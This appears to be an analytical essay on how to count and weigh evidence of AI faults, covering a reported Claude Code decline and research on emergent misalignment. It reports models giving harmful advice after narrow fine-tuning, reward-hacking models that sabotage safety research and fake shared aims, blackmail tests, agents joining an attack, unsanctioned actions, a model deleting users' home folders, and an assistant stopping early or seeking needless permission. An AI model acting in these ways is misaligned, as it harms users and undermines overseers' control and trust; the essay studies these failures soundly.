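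A second published analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), adds no independent evidence because it clearly describes the same logs as the first. It gives exactly the same numbers of sessions and tool calls, and the benvanik account belongs to Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on IREE, an open-source compiler. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. Those engineers are additional witnesses, but they share an employer and probably do similar work.

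There is also a selection effect, because thousands of developers have logs like these and the ones whose figures got worse had the most reason to publish them. If 1,000 developers kept such logs and 1% of them saw a large drop merely because their work had changed, ten developers would have figures that could lead to a widely shared post.

The group did change how it worked. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The change may have affected the March figures, but it cannot have started the decline, because reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February.

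The baseline is a bigger worry. The 6.2% figure represents 72 edits, so the first period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. Reads per edit also fell by 71% within what the analysis treats as the good period, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the following week. That is almost the same proportion as the later drop from 6.6 to 2.0. The week of 26 January is incomplete, and Vanik had lost most of his January logs, so nobody can tell from this data how much the ratio normally varies.

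One of the most quoted figures may have no baseline. Vanik wrote a script that caught the assistant when it tried to stop early, asked needless permission or blamed a failure on somebody else's changes. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that. But he added each phrase to the script after the assistant had used it. If the script did not exist before March, it would have recorded nothing however the assistant behaved. The counts by category also add up to 149 and the counts by day to 176, so neither matches the total of 173.

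Cherny's objection about hidden reasoning doesn't affect most of the analysis. The logs contain reads, edits and interruptions whether or not they contain the reasoning. The analysis also estimated that the median length of the reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February, when all of it was still visible. His objection does apply to any conclusion that Claude drew by treating hidden reasoning as absent.

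The logs even support him on one point, that hiding the reasoning text did not reduce the reasoning itself. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length closely follows the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 blocks), so Vanik could estimate the length after the text was hidden. The median was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all the text was visible, and about 600 once all of it was hidden.

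### The benchmarks

BridgeBench's headline figures compared different tests. The first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist whom Okoth quotes, called the comparison "incredibly bad science". On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication. (The first run's 83.3% and 87.6% both describe the same six tasks, so they presumably come from different ways of scoring.)

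A drop of 2.2 points on six tasks is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose the score on one task has a standard deviation of 15 points from run to run. The difference between two six-task averages then has a standard error of 8.7 points, and a drop of 2.2 points is about 0.7 times as likely if the model has become 10 points worse as it is if nothing has changed. In bratao's discussion thread *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026), a commenter who didn't know about the six tasks made the similar point that the site didn't list the number of runs, and that single runs of a language model often differ.

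The other 24 tasks had no earlier score to compare with. If the scoring methods are comparable, the model scored about 64% on them, so they may simply have been harder.

Even a careful retest on 12 April would have missed all three of Anthropic's faults. The company had undone the first on 7 April and fixed the second on 10 April, and it introduced the third on 16 April. If BridgeMind used the API, none of them could have affected its results on any date. BridgeMind was roughly right that something had gone wrong with Claude that spring, but its benchmark was not evidence of this.

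An observer who started from a 5% probability of a fault and mistakenly gave the complaints, the logs and the benchmark a likelihood ratio of 8 each would have reached 96%. Ratios of 8 for the complaints, 3 for the logs and 0.7 for the benchmark give 47%, which would still have been plenty to justify an investigation. We invented the ratios for the complaints and the logs.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites two other measurements. The security company Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's models. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so this looks like a lasting weakness rather than a decline in the spring. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That would be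 important if it holds up, but the article does not give the sample or the dates needed to connect it with any particular change.

The most useful benchmark result came from Anthropic's own investigation. The company had earlier tested the instruction to write less for several weeks without seeing a drop. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction than without it. The other two faults cannot explain this result, since the comparison varied only the instructions. It could still be due to chance, because Anthropic does not say how many lines and evaluations it tried. But removing one instruction had little downside, so the company was right to do it at once.

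### Which change could explain which signal?

The table compares the main signals with the three listed changes and with adaptive thinking, the February change that Cherny named in his April reply. "Too late" means the change came after the signal.

| Signal | Adaptive thinking (9 February) | Lower effort (4 March) | Reasoning bug (26 March) | Instruction to write less (16 April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
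| Fewer reads per edit from mid-February | Possible | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Complaints in early March that Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Possible | Likely | Too late | Too late |
| Forgetfulness and repetition from late March | Possible | Possible | Likely | Too late |
| Usage limits running out faster than expected | Unclear | Should have the opposite effect | Likely | Too late |
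| Invented details at high effort, early April | Suspected by Cherny | Ruled out | Possible | Too late |
| BridgeBench retest, 12 April | Possible | Already undone | Already fixed | Too late |
| 3% drop in Anthropic's evaluation | Held fixed | Held fixed | Held fixed | Yes |

The reasoning bug shows how one fault can produce two signals that seem unrelated. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To save users money, Anthropic wanted to clear that reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour, but the bug caused it to be cleared again on every later turn. Claude Code kept working, increasingly without any record of its reasons, so it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

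The deletions also interfered with the cache, which stores text the model has already processed so that the next request takes less computation. Once the reasoning was gone, the stored text no longer matched the conversation, so the model had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

Both complaints are therefore good evidence of a fault, but of the same fault. The link to the usage limits is less certain, because Anthropic had also tightened limits at peak hours. If the bug was responsible, the sessions that used up their limits fastest should be the ones that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic could check this in its records, but it has not published such a comparison.

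### The decline in February

Anthropic's three changes do not explain the start of the decline Laurenzo reported. She dated it to February, and reads per edit had more than halved by the middle of that month, over two weeks before the first change.

The effort setting was probably not a large part of her problem later on either. vibecodehq quotes her as saying that no combination of effort settings had changed the assistant's tendency to take the easiest path. The estimated length of its reasoning also barely changed after Anthropic lowered the default effort setting.

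The dates only loosely fit the most obvious explanation, adaptive thinking. The ratio was 5.2 in the week of 9 February, when the feature became the default, and dropped to 2.8 the week after. Cherny also ties the feature to the launch of Opus 4.6. If the group changed models at the same time, a reader of its logs cannot separate the effect of adaptive thinking from that of the new model.

Another user sent Cherny five transcripts. In a second reply, Cherny wrote that this user's sessions had all run at high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. On the turns where the model had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning, and that his team was investigating.

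This evidence is more specific than the complaint counts, but it doesn't show how often the model was right when it did not reason. If the model skips reasoning on most easy turns and gets nearly all of them right, a few failures without reasoning may be no more than we would expect, but if most turns without reasoning go wrong, the feature has a serious fault.

Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user who had sent the transcripts tried it and soon reported similar failures, while another user said the change made a huge difference. The first user's result does not rule out adaptive thinking as a cause, because the reasoning bug was still active that week and could have caused the new failures by itself.

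Vanik's group was in an unusually good position to determine the cause, because it ran up to fifty sessions at once. It could have turned adaptive thinking off in a random half of them and compared reads per edit. A few days of this would have been more informative than two months of old logs.

Anthropic's April account does not mention adaptive thinking. Perhaps the company had ruled it out as a cause by then, or regarded the February decline as a separate question, since it says it was investigating the past month's reports. Willison (2026) concluded from the account that the models themselves were not to blame. That conclusion is fair for the three changes Anthropic listed, but too strong for the whole case while the effect of adaptive thinking remains unknown.

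### What users still objected to

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's first responses than about the faults. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Others objected that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's bug report while Cherny was discussing a possible fault on another website. Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency. It told Nolan that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had fully documented, and that it had shipped fixes.

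InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who thought it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and who wanted at least a notice of each change. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every such change, release risky changes gradually and explain product decisions through a new account on X. These measures should catch more faults, but they don't include a promise to announce every change. Users on Reddit also complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's explanation does not address this, so it remains another possible cause.

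A more serious accusation was that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and that it lowered the effort setting because long reasoning made the product appear frozen. It also concedes that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The complaints don't show which motive was the real one, because users would have noticed the same loss of quality either way.

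Vanik's evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high depends on two hours with little data. After early March, the highest hourly median length of reasoning in his logs was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before, and he took this as a sign of rationing. But the highest median comes from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from one with 50. Every other hour has more than 270. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

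Some users doubted that the fixes were complete. One told Anthropic after its announcement that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, although the last fault Anthropic listed had ended on 20 April. A few such complaints would be normal for a product with this many users. Anthropic would have to compare the number of complaints before and after each fix to tell whether there were more than normal, and its account doesn't give those figures.

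## When do many misdeeds count as one fault in the model?

The changes Anthropic listed in April 2026 were all to the software and instructions around the model. A fault can also lie in the model itself, as a disposition it picked up in training. Such a disposition may cause failures in tests on unrelated topics, and in many copies of the model at once. The company then has to decide whether six failed safety tests mean six faults or one, and whether a hundred misbehaving copies count as a hundred pieces of evidence.

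### Insecure code and harmful advice

In February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning about it.

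Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user fed up with their husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model to narrow down the cause. None of them became misaligned in a similar way.

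| Training data | Explanation that the result counts against |
|---|---|
| Secure code | Any training on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching | Insecure code has this effect in any context |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Losing the habit of refusing has this effect |

The second comparison is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the model perceives behind the code makes the difference. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* thought that a harmless request might simply be a strong cue for harmless behaviour. On either reading, the training data caused the whole cluster of misbehaviour, since the same model trained on secure code did not show it.

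### Models that learn to cheat

Reward hacking can have a similar effect. A model that reward hacks earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that several measures of misalignment rose together in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. These models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

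Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Their misalignment score averages ten components, eight of which come from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two test whether the model will use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it will frame a colleague to increase its influence.

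Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. With an added instruction that cheating was acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. As with the insecure code, the broad effect seems to depend on what the act means in context. This may not hold for every model, because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

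Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model came to endorse that view. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a cheating model that had not seen the documents, and it scored higher on all ten components.

All ten components gave results in the same direction. If they were independent and the documents made no difference, that would happen about once in a thousand times. However, they all describe the same nine training runs, four with the documents and five without, so Jose and Stastny compared whole runs. The four runs with the documents all scored higher than the five without, which would happen by chance once in 126 times (p = 0.008). This is still good evidence, but the p-value is about eight times as large as the one from counting components.

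### Turning a feature up and down

Researchers can test a suspected cause inside a model by altering the model's internal state, just as engineers can test a suspected software change by undoing it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, after finding that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car repair also made it broadly misaligned.

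While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features, each of which is active in only some texts. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful training. They then changed each one directly, a technique called steering:

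new activations = old activations + strength × direction of the feature

A positive strength turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. If the feature is a common cause, turning it up in a normal model should produce many kinds of misbehaviour, and turning it down in a misaligned model should reduce them together. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could do both while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it down reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code or bad advice.

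Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Training on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give it. Those characters have other bad habits, so the model picks those up too.

Steering needs a control, because pushing a model's activations in any direction might make it misbehave. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered features selected for their meaning, such as manipulation or sarcasm, and compared them with 50 random features per model. Both sets came from the same pool of 200 features that had increased most. The table gives the highest rate of misaligned answers each feature produced with at most 10% of answers incoherent, averaged over features.

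| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because only a fifth of the selected features produced misalignment at all. One feature in a fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while harmful training had never produced more than 35%. That result shows the effect of pushing strongly on the feature, but not how much the feature contributed to the misalignment that came from training.

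Turning a feature down is a better test of that. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 1% in some models this way, but the features that best produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it when turned down. Turning up features linked to safety, which the harmful training had weakened, also helped. Further training helped too. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment caused by training on insecure code by using about 120 examples of secure code. If several different treatments work, the success of one does not prove that it removed the original cause.

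The features also have different effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, turning up "toxic persona" made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of misbehaviour as any of the misaligned models. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced three distinct kinds of answer, one of which was megalomaniac declarations.

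There may therefore be one fault or several, depending on whether we look at the training data or inside the model. For a developer deciding which training data to remove, the cluster has one cause, but an engineer trying to detect or suppress the misbehaviour inside the model may need to deal with several features.

### Other explanations

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of this kind do not rule out simpler explanations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, the model gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses, or 5.9%. After training on harmless answers with a scatological theme, the figure was 4.5%. Perhaps any unusual training disturbs a model's good behaviour, and the harmful content matters less than it seems.

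In this model, though, harmful content seems to matter a lot. Vetter and colleagues trained the same model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and 23% to 27% of its answers were misaligned. With good advice on the same subjects, at most 0.4% were. The two teams trained and scored their models somewhat differently, so we should not subtract one team's figure from the other's. Even so, odd data alone probably wouldn't explain a rate of 25%, though it could easily explain 5%.

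Scoring can also be a shared source of error. One model grader usually marks the answers on every topic, so a lenient or strict grader could shift every measure at once. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different graders and rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In another set, the rate was 27% or 42% depending on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. A grader's bias would also affect a comparison model, so the difference between two models is more trustworthy than either rate.

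A feature's name can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, which are simple classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's activations. Both wrongly flagged at least 87% of cases in which the model was openly sarcastic or reciting an actor's line. A "toxic persona" feature might similarly respond to talk of villains as well as to villainous behaviour. The steering experiments partly address this worry because they change the feature and measure what the model does.

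*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. One of the *Nature* referees similarly objected that researchers already knew a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so it was no surprise that narrow training could disable refusals in general.

Betley and colleagues replied that losing refusals is different from becoming misaligned. Models that had lost their refusals complied with harmful requests, but did not start giving harmful answers to harmless questions. Models that had never had safety training, including a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested, also became misaligned, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence from Betley and colleagues' own model without safety training is weaker, because it answered everything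 in code and they had to embed their questions in a programming task.

The referee also pointed out that on a second set of questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues responded with results from the newer GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates and gave misaligned answers to their main questions about half the time.

The persona explanation is also incomplete. Vetter and colleagues found web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these pages did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training data therefore seems to need more than the right subject matter to strengthen these features. Betley and colleagues still describe the cause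 as an open question.

Most of this dispute is about what happens inside the model between the training and the misbehaviour, and it makes little difference to how many faults we should count. Whether the training strengthened a villainous persona or weakened a safeguard, one change produced the cluster of misdeeds, and undoing that change should remove them.

### What six failed tests tell us

Even if all the failures come from one fault, those after the first are evidence of how far the fault reaches, so it would be a mistake for a company to ignore them.

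Suppose the company knows that a training change has left exactly one fault in its assistant, and it has safety tests on six topics. Nine out of ten such faults are narrow. A narrow fault affects one of the six topics, chosen at random, and always makes that test fail. The other one in ten is broad and makes each test fail with probability 0.8. A test on an unaffected topic fails by mistake 5% of the time. If the tests are otherwise independent, the probabilities that the first *k* tests all fail are

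P(all *k* fail | narrow) = (*k*/6) × 0.05ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − *k*/6) × 0.05ᵏ

P(all *k* fail | broad) = 0.8ᵏ

| Tests run, all failed | Probability that the fault is broad | Number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 98% | 1 |

The company already knew there was a fault, but the second failure is evidence that the fault is broad, with a likelihood ratio of about 9. If one faulty grader could have failed all the tests, the failures would be much weaker evidence about how broad the fault is.

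A model that passes a test may still have a broad fault. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data in format, such as a request for the answer as Python code. A company that tests only in ordinary prose could therefore miss part of a broad fault. A model's internal features may sometimes reveal the fault sooner. When Wang and colleagues made only 5% of the training data harmful, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active, although the model scored 0% on their misalignment test.

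That test can also miss a related fault. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on the test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The "toxic persona" feature was also more active in this model.

The company should therefore keep separate figures for how probable a fault is, how many faults there are and how much harm they do. Suppose it has 100,000 sessions a week. One fault certainly exists and spoils 2% of sessions at a cost of $1 each, or $2,000 a week. Another has only a 5% chance of existing, but if it does, it destroys $10,000 worth of files in one session out of 10,000. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 10 × $10,000 = $5,000 a week. The second fault deserves more urgent attention, even though the first might make the model fail all six safety tests and the second might make it fail none.

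### Counting actions, runs and agents

Copies of one model share their training, so they may all have the same fault. The choice of what to count therefore matters. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models in 10 of 122 test runs. One model took 17 of those actions.

| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
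| Actions within affected runs | 19 in 10 runs | 1.9 per affected run |
| Actions by one model | 17 of 19 | 89% |

If the 19 actions had fallen at random among the 122 runs, they would have affected about 18 runs instead of 10. So either one unsanctioned action made another more likely, or some runs were riskier from the start. Counting the actions as 19 independent events would exaggerate the evidence. The better figure for how often a run goes wrong is 8.2% (10 of 122), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

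Even the overall rate of 8.2% may not match any one model's rate. If each run used a single model, eight or nine of the ten affected runs came from the same one. Suppose, for illustration, that this model had 40 of the 122 runs. Its rate would be at least 20%, and the combined rate for the others would be at most about 2%. A company choosing a model needs each model's rate and number of runs.

Misdeeds are even harder to count when agents communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 communicating agents, or 58%, had joined one attack. If the agents had decided independently, the margin of error on that share would be about 3 percentage points. But agents that share a model may have the same weakness, and agents that exchange messages can persuade or copy one another. In the next group, all or none of the agents might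 join an attack, depending on what the first few do.

This attack counts as one event when estimating how often such attacks happen. But the number of agents that joined matters a lot when estimating how much damage an attack can do, because 700 agents can try far more things than one. Roughly 500 other agents did not join. If all the agents ran the same model, its training did not by itself make joining inevitable, and something else, such as which messages an agent had read, made the difference. Running the same agents without letting them communicate would show how many misbehave on their own.

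Several user reports can also stem from the same mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had most often tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, so that it could use a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened when Codex had full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) or automatic review.

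These reports describe separate losses, but mostly the same fault. There may have been other faults, since the statement uses the words "most commonly" and does not give the number of reports that fitted the pattern. The number of reports also depends on the conditions, because a sandbox would probably block the deletion without preventing the mistake, leaving the user with nothing to report. The model may therefore have made this mistake far more than a handful of times. To find out, OpenAI could search its records for attempts to delete the home folder, including those that failed.

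### Reports, incidents and causes

The same counting problem arises in public records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database (a public archive) and the OECD's incident monitor are both built largely from news coverage. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report some incidents to governments, and the EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. These schemes differ in what they count and how much information they collect about causes.

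| Scheme | What it counts | Treatment of causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, each with one or more published reports | A later incident can be a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have | Software groups news articles by event, not by underlying fault |
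| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The developer describes the incident but need not identify the fault |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The provider reports once it finds a likely causal link between system and harm, then investigates |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The developer supplies a root-cause analysis and may cover similar incidents in one report |

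A causal link under the AI Act connects the system with the harm. For the file deletions, showing that Codex deleted the folder would be enough, even if nobody knew why it did so. Two incidents with the same legal cause could therefore come from different faults.

Suppose five users lose their home folders through the same mistake, and newspapers publish thirty articles about two of the cases. There are thirty reports, five harmful events and one fault, but a database that relies on the press may contain only two incidents. As with complaints, the number of incidents could rise the following year because there were more faults, more affected users or more publicity. The AI Incident Database's variants come closest to separating these possibilities, but its editors can identify a variant only if someone has found the cause.

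Grouping incidents by their symptoms could hide separate faults. In Anthropic's 2025 case, complaints that looked like one general decline came from three bugs, and a single entry would have hidden two of them. An incident record should therefore have a separate field for the suspected fault, which investigators can leave blank at first and change later without altering the recorded number of people harmed.
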